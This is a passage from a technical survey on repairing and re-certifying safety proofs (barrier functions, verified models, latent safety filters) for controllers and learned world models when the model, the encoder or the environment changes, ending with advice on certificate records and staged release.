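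The repair region is a box around the obstacle. By default, it extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle between 2 and 3 m along one axis gets a repair region from 0 to 5 m. Outside the box, the old policy and the old function B still apply. Inside it, the system uses a local function B_new and, if necessary, a local policy. B_new must be positive in the obstacle, at most zero wherever the system can enter the box, and meet the usual decrease condition inside the box.

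The two functions also have to fit together at the border. Multiplying B_new by a positive number α doesn't affect its validity, so the engineer can choose α to make them fit. The conditions are:

- **On entry:** α times the highest B_new just after entering is at most λ times the lowest B just before.
- **On exit:** the highest B just after leaving is at most αλ′ times the lowest B_new just before.

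Suppose λ and λ′, the constants in the two decrease conditions, are both 0.5. If B is at least −0.8 just before entry and B_new is at most −0.2 just after, then −0.2α must be at most −0.4, so α must be at least 2. If B_new is at least −0.5 just before exit and B is at most −0.6 just after, then −0.6 must be at most −0.25α, so α can be at most 2.4. Any α from 2 to 2.4 works.

These conditions are stricter than safety requires. It would be enough for B_new to be at most zero on entry and B to be at most zero after exit. A careless repair is likely to break the exit condition. For example, a vehicle might swerve around the new obstacle and leave the box at a speed or angle from which the old policy hits a wall.

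### Three stages of local repair

A neural barrier function computes features of the state, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Lv and colleagues begin by changing only those weights. Suppose there are two features, with values (1, 0) at a point of entry and (2, 1) at a point in the obstacle. Weights of (−1, 1) give −1 at both points, so the function doesn't separate them. Changing the weights to (−1, 3) keeps the value at the entry point at −1 and raises the value in the obstacle to 1.

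With the features and the policy fixed, each barrier condition is a linear inequality in the weights. The method writes these inequalities for a grid of states, with a margin that covers the states in between, then solves a standard linear program to look for weights that satisfy them all. The solution also gives the total amount by which the best weights violate the inequalities. If that total is zero, the local certificate is valid and only the border check remains.

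Changing the certificate can't help if the policy drives the system into the obstacle, so the second stage also adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the total violation. It then solves the linear program again, and repeats both steps until the violation reaches zero or time runs out. The third stage trains a new policy and a new certificate inside the box.

For a later obstacle, the method starts from the previous repair's certificate and policy instead of the original ones. It stretches and shifts one box onto the other so that the old features still apply. Because the policy carries over, a later repair that succeeds in the first stage may use a policy that an earlier repair has already adapted.

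### How well local repair worked

The tests covered four small simulated systems, including a pendulum and an underpowered car that has to climb a hill. Five obstacles appeared in each system, one after another. The method repaired the certificate in all 20 cases, 15 in the first stage, three in the second and two in the third.

| System | Repair for the first obstacle | Repair for each later obstacle | Retraining everything for the first obstacle |
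|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 to 15 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11 to 54 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 28 to 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83 to 86 s | failed within two hours |

Retraining everything also did not succeed within two hours for any later obstacle. Lv and colleagues report that local repair was 17.3 times faster on average where retraining succeeded, but that average covers only three cases, whose speedups were about 22, 26 and 3.5. The smallest speedup was for the mountain car, which needed local retraining. Local repair also succeeded in the 17 cases where retraining failed, which is a stronger result than the speedup. After all five obstacles, the repaired systems received 16.2% less reward on average than the original policy.

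The size of the box matters a great deal. The table shows the repair time for the third obstacle, without the border check:

| Size relative to the default | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | failed | failed |
| 0.8 | 8 s | 11 s |
| 1.0 | 12 s | 15 s |
| 1.2 | 95 s | 160 s |
| 1.4 | needed local retraining (403 s) | needed local retraining (863 s) |

A small box probably leaves too little room to steer around the obstacle, while a large one adds states where the conditions must hold. The engineer can start with a small box and enlarge it if the repair fails.

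The alternative to a repair is a safety shield, which is ready immediately but uses computing time on every run. In the tests with one obstacle, 200 runs with a shield took between 102 and 1,403 seconds of computation, depending on the system. At those rates, a repair takes less total computing time than a shield after roughly 50 to 130 runs. The median repair took 29 seconds, far longer than a moving car has to react, so the system still needs a shield or a fallback controller until the repair finishes.

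Local repair handles new unsafe regions but not a general change in the dynamics, because outside the box the proof still uses the old function B and the old model. If the brakes weaken, the dynamics change everywhere, and B may fail far from any obstacle. Lv and colleagues leave model errors out of scope, but they note that an engineer who knows a bound on the error can enlarge the obstacle or the margins. Although their experiments don't test it, the border argument should also work when the dynamics change only inside a known area, such as a patch of ice, because the proof doesn't use the old model there.

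### When the dynamics change everywhere

The engineer can sometimes keep the barrier function and correct the controller. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) describes methods that learn the difference between the model and the real system, then include it in the filter that enforces the barrier condition. If a heavy load reduces the effect of every braking command by 10%, the filter can command 5.6 m/s² to get about 5 m/s². This works only if the higher command is within the brakes' limit, and the proof also needs a bound on the error in the learned difference.

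*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) carries a barrier function from a simple model to a more complicated system. The method needs a *simulation function*, which bounds how far the two systems' behaviour can drift apart, and a safety margin to cover that drift. For instance, if a real drone always stays within 0.3 m of the path of its simple model, the model has to keep an extra 0.3 m from every obstacle. The method kept a simulated quadrotor from colliding with anything in a cluttered space. The simulation function may be hard to derive for a complex system.

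### Changing the model, controller and proof together

Fulton and Platzer update the model, the controller and the proof together. They start with a package of differential equations for the environment, a control program, a safety property and a script that proves the property in KeYmaera X. A *verification-preserving model update* takes this package and returns a new one whose script proves the new model safe. The update changes the equations to fit the data, since they are an assumption about the world, and then derives the control program and the proof from the new equations.

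The simplest update replaces a symbol with a measured value. For a car at speed v with maximum braking B, the proof script relies on the distance to the obstacle staying above v²/(2B). If tests show that B is 4, the update replaces B with 4 in the equations, the controller and the proof script, and the car brakes earlier.

Other updates must change more than a number. Suppose an engineer adds a disturbance that can reduce braking by up to 0.5 m/s². The update adds a term to the equations, replaces B with B − 0.5 wherever the controller calculates a braking distance, and adapts the proof. With B = 5, the car must now allow 44.4 m instead of 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. When a fixed obstacle starts to move in a circle, the update makes the controller keep away from the whole circle and adds proof steps showing that the obstacle never leaves it. The most ambitious update starts without a model,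 learns linear equations from recorded data, then constructs a controller and a proof for them.

Checking the new proof catches mistakes in the update itself. The paper's printed equations for the circling obstacle, x′ = −y and y′ = −x, describe a hyperbola. A circle requires y′ = x. A theorem prover would reject a proof that an obstacle following the printed equations stays on a circle.

These updates can take a lot of computation, so Fulton and Platzer recommend making them before deployment. The engineer predicts how the model might be wrong and prepares a verified package for each possibility. The running system then has to find out which possibility is right.

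### Acting safely under several models

The algorithm for this is called *model update learning*. At each step, it:

1. discards every model whose ModelPlex monitor rejects the last observation;
2. finds the actions that are safe under all the remaining models;
3. lets the learning system choose one of them.

Suppose the candidate braking rates are 4, 5 and 6 m/s². With 45 m of clear road, the car must stay below 19.0 m/s, the limit for the lowest rate. The car then brakes for half a second on an empty road and slows by 2.5 m/s. This rules out 4 and 6 m/s², and the limit rises to 21.2 m/s.

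Under the safety theorem, the system never reaches an unsafe state if one of the starting models is accurate. The accurate model's monitor never rejects an observation, so that model always stays in the set. Every action the system takes is safe under all the remaining models, including the accurate one, so the system doesn't need to identify which model is accurate.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the set of models eventually shrinks to only the accurate one if, in every state, some safe action would expose each wrong model and the system keeps trying such actions. Otherwise, the car may stay safe but keep driving at the lowest limit.

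In a simulated test, the algorithm operated a cruise control that follows another car. An unknown factor, which could change between episodes, multiplied the effect of every acceleration command. Over 1,000 training episodes, the algorithm had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method that relies on a single verified model, had 204. The new algorithm also earned more reward. The test confirms that it works when its assumptions hold, but doesn't show what happens when they fail.

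Feng and colleagues extend the approach from a finite list of models to ranges of parameters and noisy measurements. Their system limits the total probability of error and uses up part of that allowance each time it tightens a bound. In one simulation, an aircraft meets another that may not be following the collision-avoidance rules. The aircraft assumes the worst until it has evidence that the other is cooperating, and then manoeuvres less sharply. It had no crashes in training, while an unshielded aircraft averaged 987, and its final reward was almost as high (6.6 against 6.7). A shield that always assumed the worst also prevented crashes but scored only 4.5.

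### If the true model is missing

Suppose the candidate models have braking rates of 5, 6 and 7 m/s², but the car's real rate is 4. A hard braking test contradicts all three, leaving the set empty. Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model. When no models remain, every action meets this condition, so the algorithm stops restricting the car just when all its models have been shown to be wrong. An implementation should therefore trigger the fallback controller when the set is empty.

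The outcome is worse if the car never brakes hard. All three models then remain candidates, and the car drives at up to 21.2 m/s with 45 m of clear road, although it needs 56 m to stop from that speed.

The engineer can reduce this risk by using models that cover ranges. For example, a model that assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² covers a car that brakes at 4.3, which a list of exact values would miss. Ranges don't help with causes that nobody thought of, such as an obstacle that starts to move.

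### If no action is safe under every model

Each model's controller check ensures that the system will have a safe action next time under that model, but not that any single action will be safe under all the models. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example with two equally likely models. In both, an agent can move from its starting point to a second place and return safely, but the safe way back is the upper path in one model and the lower path in the other. An agent that makes the move knows that a safe return exists but not which path to take.

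The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a common safe action always exists. If it doesn't, step 2 of the algorithm returns an empty list and the system has no permitted action. The assumption is reasonable for braking but fails when the models require opposite actions, such as swerving left in one and right in the other.

Checking in advance whether one policy works for every model can be difficult. According to *Policies Grow on Trees* (2024), this is in general much harder than finding a separate successful policy for each model, which a computer can do in polynomial time. A common policy may need memory so that it can use past observations to identify the model. In an example from *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), each of three final actions succeeds in only one environment, so the agent can be sure of success only if it first uses two harmless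 actions that reveal which environment it is in.

The remedy is to gather information while some action is still safe in every possible case. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a robot had to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it didn't know. No crossing point was safe for every possible position of the bridge. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge.

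Some control methods try out candidate controllers. *Finite-Time Analysis of Supervisory Switching Control via Graph-Structured Model Evaluation* (2026) proves stability guarantees for certain linear systems under a supervisor that switches between controllers, even though some of them may make the system unstable. Such guarantees let the state grow for a while, which may be acceptable for a room's temperature but not for a car approaching an obstacle.

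### If a discarded model becomes true again

Suppose one model describes a dry road, where the car brakes at 7 m/s², and the other describes a wet road, where it brakes at 4 m/s². On a dry morning, the car discards the wet model and drives at 25 m/s with 45 m of clear road ahead. Then it starts to rain. The car now needs 78 m to stop, but it has discarded the only model that could have predicted this.

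Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the end of each subtask. In their example, a car has to get through an intersection with another car and then past a pedestrian who may step into the road. The method is safe if every state in which one subtask can end is a safe starting state under all the models of the next subtask. The car above therefore has to slow to 19 m/s before it restores the wet model. If it restored the model at 25 m/s, it might have no safe action left on a wet road.

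Restoring the set protects the car only from changes between subtasks. If it can start raining at any moment, the set must be based on a model in which the road may become wet at any time, and this keeps the limit at 19 m/s even in sunshine. *Robustness of Uncertain Switching Nonlinear Feedback Systems against Large Time-Variation* (2020) derives a related restriction for controllers that switch and reset, a maximum average rate at which the system may change. It also assumes that at least one candidate controller works at every moment.

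### When no repair exists

A failed search doesn't prove that a repair is impossible. For the mountain car's first obstacle, the first two stages of local repair failed and the third succeeded. To show that no repair exists, the engineer has to rule out every controller, not just the current one.

Control theorists call the set of states from which some controller can keep the system safe forever the *viability kernel*. Outside it, neither a new certificate nor a new policy will help. The kernel is usually hard to calculate, so engineers often use a smaller set, the states from which a particular backup policy keeps the system safe. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) describes this set as an inner approximation. A state outside it may still be in the kernel, so another policy could work there. For a car that can only brake, it is easy to tell whether another policy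 could help, because if full braking can't stop the car in time, no other controller can.

If no controller is safe, the engineer has to restrict the task or the operating conditions, and the proof often shows how. In one of the train models by Feng and colleagues, the guaranteed braking is θB − φ, where B is the strongest braking command, θ is the lowest possible effectiveness of the brakes and φ is the largest possible push from other causes, such as a slope. If B is 1 m/s², θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.3 m/s², the guaranteed braking is 0.5 m/s² and the train needs 400 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it has only 300 m, it must slow to 17.3 m/s. If slippery rails reduce θ to 0.3, the guaranteed braking is zero. No speed limit then makes a moving train provably safe, so it has to stay off that stretch of track.

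The new certificate depends on the restriction, so the system must enforce it, for example with a speed limiter.

Fixing the hardware may be cheaper than accepting a restriction. If the car gets new brake pads and a test again supports a braking deceleration of at least 5 m/s², the original certificate applies without a new proof.

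## Revisions that change the model's variables, and large learned world models

Most of the repairs so far assume that the old and new models use the same variables. The car's barrier function, d − v²/10, needs a distance and a speed, and the revised models still had both. Sometimes engineers change the variables too, for example when they replace a hand-written model with a learned one. The old certificate then refers to quantities that the new model lacks, and nobody can recheck it without first working out how the old and new variables correspond.

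### Carrying a proof from a simple model to a detailed one

Suppose a robot patrols a corridor that ends at a staircase. A simple model has three states: Far from the stairs, Near them, and Fallen. The policy is to drive towards the stairs when Far and back away when Near. Under this policy, the robot can move only to Far or Near from either of those states, so it never falls in this model.

A more detailed model gives the distance to the stairs in metres and lets the robot drive up to 1 m per step. To use the simple proof, an engineer counts every distance above 2 m as Far, every distance from 0 to 2 m as Near, and anything past the edge as Fallen. This translation is a *simulation relation* if it meets three conditions:

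- Every starting state of the detailed model corresponds to a starting state of the simple model.
- For every step that the detailed model can take under the policy, the simple model can take a step between the corresponding states.
- Unsafe states of the detailed model correspond only to unsafe states of the simple model.

Every run of the detailed model then matches a run of the simple one, step by step. Since no run of the simple model reaches Fallen, no run of the detailed model reaches an unsafe state.

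| Step in the detailed model | Step in the simple model | Does the simple model allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m to 5 m | Far to Far | yes |
| 2.1 m to 1.1 m | Far to Near | yes |
| 1.1 m to 2.1 m | Near to Far | yes |
| 2.1 m to 0.4 m past the edge | Far to Fallen | no |

The last row comes from a revision made after the floor was polished, when the robot could slide up to 2.5 m in one step. This single new transition breaks the relation, so the proof no longer covers the detailed model. If the engineer adds a step from Far to Fallen to the simple model, the proof fails. But the engineer can instead change the translation to count every distance up to 3 m as Near. A robot that starts a step more than 3 m from the stairs ends it at least 0.5 m away, so the old proof applies again. The robot now turns back at 3 m instead of 2 m.

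Computer scientists call the simple model a *sound abstraction* of the detailed one. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require a world model to cover all safety-relevant effects and, if feasible, to overapproximate them. The certified range of the simple model's proof is then every detailed model that the simple model soundly abstracts, whatever variables the detailed model has.

For example, suppose engineers replace the distance with map coordinates, a heading and a load. None of these appears in the proof, but the engineers can use the map to find the distance to the stairs, so they can still sort every state into Far, Near or Fallen. If the robot rolls at most 1.5 m per step on the original floor, even with the heaviest load, the old 2 m border still works.

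Suppose the new model records only how far the wheels have turned. Wheels slip, so the same reading could come from a robot 3 m from the stairs or from one that has already fallen. The engineer has to treat that reading as unsafe, and if every reading is ambiguous, the engineer can't prove that the robot is safe. Learned models can also represent safe and unsafe situations identically.

### When a retrained encoder moves the coordinates

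A learned world model usually has an *encoder*, a neural network that compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called a *latent*. A second network predicts the next latent from the current one and the action. Engineers can compute a barrier function or safe set on the latent, but retraining the encoder can change what each number represents.

Suppose the first number in the car's latent is a tenth of the clear road in metres, and the second is a tenth of the speed in metres per second. The barrier function d − v²/10 becomes 10z₁ − 10z₂². A car at 20 m/s with 10 m of clear road has the latent (1, 2), and the barrier function gives −30, which correctly classifies the car as unsafe. A retrained encoder might store the same two numbers in the opposite order, because the order doesn't affect how well the model predicts. The latent is then (2, 1) and the old barrier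 function gives 10, which classifies the car as safe even though it needs 40 m to stop and has only 10 m.

If the new latent contains everything the old one did, the engineer can translate it back to the old one. Here that means swapping the two numbers. For a real encoder, the engineer could run both versions on the same logged images and train a function that predicts the old latent from the new one. If the barrier function has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the translation is wrong by at most 0.03, the barrier value is wrong by at most 0.06, which the certificate's margin has to cover. However, the engineer can measure the translation error only in situations that were logged. The engineer also has to recheck the barrier conditions, because retraining usually changes the predicted dynamics too.

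The simplest alternative is to keep the old encoder for the safety check and use the new one only for planning. This preserves the coordinates, but the safety check still lacks any information the old encoder failed to capture.

### Information that the encoder discards

No translation can recover information that the new encoder has dropped. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles this by counting a latent as safe only if no unsafe state of the real system maps to it. The paper proves that a barrier function on the latent space keeps the real system safe if the function's safe region stays within these latents, with a margin for the model's prediction error. After retraining, engineers have to work out again which latents are safe.

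Mootz and colleagues add a margin for discarded information to the margin for prediction error described earlier. They call the set of states that share a latent a *fiber*. The *fiber defect* is the most that true safety can fall below its value at a chosen reference state on that fiber. In one of their examples, the barrier function is 0.5 and the fiber defect is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1 when the prediction error is zero.

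They trained 60 small encoders for a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on a track. Half were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent. The table leaves out one ordinary encoder whose controller drove the cart off the track.

| | Ordinary training | Position must be recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
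| Encoders for which the bound leaves a usable safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

True safety is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end, so a defect of 0.80 spans most of the scale. The encoders with better safety bounds predicted slightly less accurately on average. An operator who accepts a retrained encoder because it predicts better could therefore lose the certificate without noticing. These encoders received the cart's true state rather than images, and the defects were estimated from samples, so the experiment doesn't certify any of the encoders.

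### Safety filters on a learned latent

A *latent safety filter* checks each action that a planner proposes and substitutes a backup action if the latent indicates danger. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this with the safety value function V, the worst future margin from each state. One of its latents has 544 numbers, so calculating V on a grid with 50 points for each number would require about 10⁹²⁴ points. A neural network has to approximate V instead.

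The filter learns from futures that the world model predicts. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model can hallucinate in situations that its training data barely covers, and the filter then fails too. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user add a constraint at run time by supplying an image of what to avoid. This changes the safety specification but not the world model. Its filter compares latents using a calibrated similarity threshold, so engineers would have to recalibrate the threshold after retraining the encoder.

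Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared three ways of building a safety filter in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Their simulated robot, a ball in a maze, had to avoid the walls and a block visible only through its camera. Each filter used a classifier to score how dangerous an action was, and refused actions that scored above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using unsafe actions that the classifier had not been trained on, so that a new unsafe action would have at most a 2% chance of passing.

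| Encoder that the filter uses | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's | 1.8% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| The world model's, also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the first used an encoder that left out the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter never distinguished the safe scene from the unsafe one. It still came close to the target because most dangers involved walls. An average guarantee can therefore hold even when a filter fails on one type of danger, so an operator should check each type separately after retraining.

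The 2% bound requires engineers to freeze the encoder and the classifier before they look at the calibration examples, so retraining either one means calibrating again. Engineers can reuse stored examples if the new networks haven't trained on them and the world hasn't changed. A 2% bound needs at least 49 unsafe examples, and a 0.1% bound needs at least 999. A system that learns from its mistakes will tend to train on these examples, and any it trains on can no longer be used for calibration.

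With a separate safety encoder, the filter and its coordinates stay the same when engineers revise the world model. But a planner that uses the revised model may propose different actions, and the bound holds only if new unsafe actions resemble the calibration examples. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left the extension to a planner's own actions to future work. Their results also come from only one maze and one world model.

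### A filter that reacts to prediction errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, keep the world model fixed and make the filter more cautious when its predictions fail. At each step, the filter:

1. measures the distance between the latent that the model predicted and the latent that the encoder finds;
2. uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next predicted latent;
3. searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value;
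4. switches to the backup action if that value is too low.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. The prediction errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that cars with earlier filters hit. One of those earlier filters measured how much several predictions disagreed, but they agreed closely in the slippery zone because they were all wrong in the same way.

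The theorem behind the method limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With typical settings, it might guarantee with 95% confidence that this happens in at most 17% of 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't limit the number of collisions, because V itself may be wrong. It also assumes that the new run resembles the ones used to set the largest permitted radius. If those runs had no slippery zone, the theorem doesn't cover the slippery run, although the method worked there.

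The methods differ in what they guarantee and in what engineers have to redo after they retrain the encoder:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function on the latent | The real system stays safe if both margins are large enough | The barrier function and both margins |
| Calibrated threshold | The average chance of accepting an unsafe action | The classifier and its threshold |
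| Adaptive radius | How often the prediction error exceeds the radius | The value function and the largest permitted radius |

No published test seems to compare a latent filter before and after its encoder is retrained, so we don't know how much of the old filter would remain valid after a small update in practice.

### Proposals for agents that learn and verify together

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world to drift away from any model of it, partly because powerful AI systems will create new situations. They give the example of people driving more aggressively around self-driving cars after getting used to them. Their proposal allows for continued training at run time and includes a runtime monitor and a trusted backup system.

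Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes to make verification part of learning. The plan has four components:

- The agent's reward comes from a formal specification.
- A verifier checks the policy while the agent learns.
- The agent keeps estimating how far its simplified world model departs from the real environment.
- In an unfamiliar situation, a language model writes a new world model as a program, and a verifier checks it.

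The third component is close to a simulation relation with a measured error. Delgrange calls for certificates that the agent updates locally as data arrive. For example, a warehouse delivery robot may discover a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although the robot has never seen the forklifts that use that route. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data, while the certificate for the main corridor stayed valid.

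The fourth component can change the model's variables every time it runs. If a corridor is blocked, the language model rewrites the specification and the program, and the verifier checks the new version. Proving safety again avoids the translation problem, but it works only while the programs are small enough to verify quickly. Someone also has to approve the specification, because the language model writes it.

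Some of the parts already exist. Delgrange cites learned world models with a measurable abstraction error, and theorems that extend safe policy improvement to deep learning. Safe policy improvement accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one under every model that fits the data. Those theorems don't yet come with a practical algorithm that uses the world model to act. Existing estimates of abstraction error are conservative, and they often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, an assumption that fails when the policy changes. The locally updated certificates and the complete loop remain proposals, and the paper reports no experiments. Delgrange also warns that verification could become a bottleneck and that errors could build up over repeated revisions.

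### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest project in this area that Dalrymple helped to start. It began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, with a verified gatekeeper between the AI system and the world.

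ARIA (2025) said in November 2025 that it had dropped the part of the plan that would have trained specialised AI systems because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help. The £18 million for that work went to software tools instead, according to the programme's May 2026 thesis (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA also cancelled a planned second call for applications in physical systems and is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Earlier projects continue, including one that builds mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains.

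Several of the planned tools would help with model revision. Ammann describes a database that would store world models, specifications and proofs together and keep a history of every version. Adding a fact would trigger only the checks that depend on it. When a certificate failed, the database would return the counterexample, and AI agents would use it in their next attempt. Another tool would compare observations with the model at run time. The thesis doesn't report how much of the database works yet.

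The move to cybersecurity makes success more likely, but we would learn less from it about handling a world that changes. A tool can record every edit to a program, whereas brakes wear out and drivers change their habits without any such record. Under the thesis, the programme still aims to reach physical systems as the tools mature, but it has about a year left.

### Can anyone certify a model of an open world?

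Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a sound and useful model of an open world, let alone keep it certified. Their hardest examples involve people, because nobody knows how to write down every way a conversation might affect someone. Any model will therefore either leave out some effects or allow almost any outcome.

The same dilemma occurs on a street. Suppose a model assumes that pedestrians enter the road only at crossings. A car certified under this model can drive at normal speeds, but the assumption will sometimes be false. A safer model assumes that any pedestrian may step out at any moment. If this leaves the car 1 m to stop, it can't pass anyone faster than 3.2 m/s (about 11 km/h), even if it brakes at 5 m/s². The second model would rarely need revision, but few people would want a car that has to slow down this much near pedestrians.

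Proponents reply that a model can be sound without being precise, just as the car's certificate needed only a lower bound on braking. This is a good answer where physics or engineering supplies a true and useful bound. It is weaker for human behaviour, where such bounds are rare. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves ask for overapproximation only "if feasible".

A better reply is to certify a narrower claim. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that is not on a list approved by a safety board. Proving that it does so requires a model of the machine but not of human biology. If biologists later learn that an approved sequence is dangerous, the board removes it from the list and the proof about the machine still holds. But the proof no longer covers whether the list is right, which is the judgement that matters most.

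Critics also ask why a system with a guarantee would need a runtime monitor. The monitor tests whether the proof's assumptions still hold. The critics are partly right, though, because the guarantee lasts only as long as those assumptions hold.

Evidence from testing has a similar weakness, since a million miles of safe driving is less reassuring once other drivers behave differently. But a certificate, unlike a test record, lists the assumptions that have to stay true, so an operator at least knows which ones to watch. That advantage remains even if the critics are right about open worlds.

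### How large the verified systems are

The calculations with the strongest guarantees have used models far smaller than a large learned world model:

| System | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with a learned latent | 4 state variables, reduced to 2 | Lutkus and colleagues illustrated their stability theorem but didn't rigorously verify its conditions |
| Simulated quadcopter | 10 state variables, split into three parts | Safe set calculated on a grid |
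| Model of a network protocol | 2.3 million states | Numerical bounds on probabilities |
| Image classifiers | Up to 9,508 neurons | Proofs about small changes to single images |
| Latent safety filter from 2025 | 544 latent numbers | Learned approximation without a proof |

Even the world model for the ball in the maze is large by these standards. Its encoder processes images of only 64 by 64 pixels, but if its layers have the usual proportions, it has roughly 200,000 hidden units for each image. The model also uses attention layers, which multiply signals together, so splitting the neurons into on and off cases doesn't make the network linear. World models that generate video can have billions of weights, and a controller may run one for many steps in a row.

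Faster computers and AI systems that write proofs will narrow this gap, but they don't remove the main difficulty, which is proving that a simulation relation holds for every state. Such a relation can make the verified model as small as the three-state corridor, however large the detailed model is. The proof takes a line of arithmetic for the corridor, but for a learned encoder, researchers have so far only estimated from samples whether the relation holds, and they have to estimate it again after retraining.

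For now, the most practical design is probably one in which the certificate doesn't depend on the large model. A car can plan with a learned world model that engineers retrain every week, and reject any plan that fails a check against a small verified model of distance, speed and braking. The certificate then stays valid after retraining, provided that the distance and speed come from sensors that the retraining doesn't affect. It covers only collisions with obstacles that those sensors detect, and avoiding any other danger still depends on the uncertified model.

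## Approving and releasing a revised model

Once engineers have a certificate for a revised model, they have to put the model and the certificate into service together. Even a correct proof gives no protection if the car runs a different policy from the one the proof covers, or if nobody notices that one of the proof's assumptions no longer holds.

### The certificate record

Each certificate needs a record that names everything the proof depends on. Suppose a test shows that the car's brakes deliver at least 4.2 m/s², the brakes can lose up to 0.1 m/s² a week, and engineers prove the car safe for 4 m/s² or more. The record might look like this:

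| Entry | Example | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Braking model 2 | Later rechecks measure the total change from this version |
| Data used | Brake tests from 1 to 3 March | If a sensor was faulty, they can find the affected certificates |
| Specification | The car stops before the clear road ends | A different specification needs its own proof |
| Policy version | Policy 7 | The proof doesn't cover a retrained policy |
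| Certified range | Braking of 4 m/s² or more | Revisions inside this range need no new proof |
| Slack | 0.2 m/s² | It shows how much wear the certificate can absorb |
| Verifier version | Verifier 3.1 | A bug in the verifier may invalidate the proof |
| Withdrawal conditions | Two weeks without a new test, or a failed monitor check | The car must stop relying on the certificate |

Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a machine-readable "formal safety assertion" that records a property, a metric, the measured value, a description, the evidence, and the context in which the claim applies. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A car's software could therefore block any model that doesn't match its certificate. However, the hash can't detect changes in the car itself, such as worn brakes,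 and Zhao's format has no entry for the conditions under which a claim should be withdrawn.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) warns that an error in a learned environment can spread to every certification based on it. Engineers who discover a faulty dataset should therefore be able to search the records for every certificate that used it.

### What else an update can invalidate

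In their October 2026 survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues use the term *assurance renewal* for deciding whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim. They list four kinds of change that can break such a claim:

| Change | What it can invalidate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder | The calibration of the latent | A filter's old threshold now accepts dangerous states |
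| New dynamics model | Uncertainty margins and predictive filters | The filter allows for errors of 0.3 m, but the new model is sometimes wrong by 0.5 m |
| New cost function | The ranking of plans | The planner now prefers a faster route with less clearance |
| New sensor or software | Timing bounds | The reaction time rises by 0.2 seconds, which costs 4 m at 20 m/s |

In a survey citing 163 works, Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence that a world model that keeps changing can be re-certified automatically. Studies of model updates mostly measure how well the system does its task afterwards, which doesn't show that it is still safe. Benchmarks rarely test a series of updates, or a return to an earlier version when only part of the system has failed.

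### Data recorded while a safety filter was in control

Wang and colleagues also warn about logs from periods when a safety filter was overriding the policy. Suppose the policy proposes gentle braking at 2 m/s², and the filter substitutes full braking at 5 m/s². If the log pairs the proposed action with the result, a model trained on it learns that a gentle command slows the car at 5 m/s². A planner using this model will brake gently from 20 m/s and predict a stop within 40 m, but at 2 m/s² the car will need 100 m.

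The log should contain both the action the policy proposed and the action that was executed, and mark when the filter overrode the policy. A model may predict from the proposed action if it is meant to describe the policy and filter together, but then it has to include the filter's rule, and it becomes wrong when engineers change the filter.

This warning is based mainly on reasoning about how the data arise. The closest experiment in the survey used simulation to test how the labels given to overridden actions affect what a policy learns. It didn't show a retrained world model becoming dangerous.

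### From quarantine to full release

A careful release has five steps:

1. Keep new data away from the running system until engineers have checked the sensors, timestamps and overrides. Set some of the data aside for testing.
2. Freeze the revised model, then recheck the old certificate or prove a new one.
3. Run the new version alongside the old one, without letting it control anything.
4. Give the new version control of a few cars, then gradually more.
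5. Keep another version ready that is safe under the current evidence.

In the third step, engineers compare the new model's predictions with what happens and count how often its safety filter would have intervened. They should also check whether the old and new models lead to different decisions. Wang and colleagues call a difference between two models *decision-critical* if it changes something that matters for safety, such as which plans are feasible. With 43 m of clear road, a plan remains feasible if its predicted stopping distance changes from 30 to 32 m, but not if it changes from 42 to 44 m.

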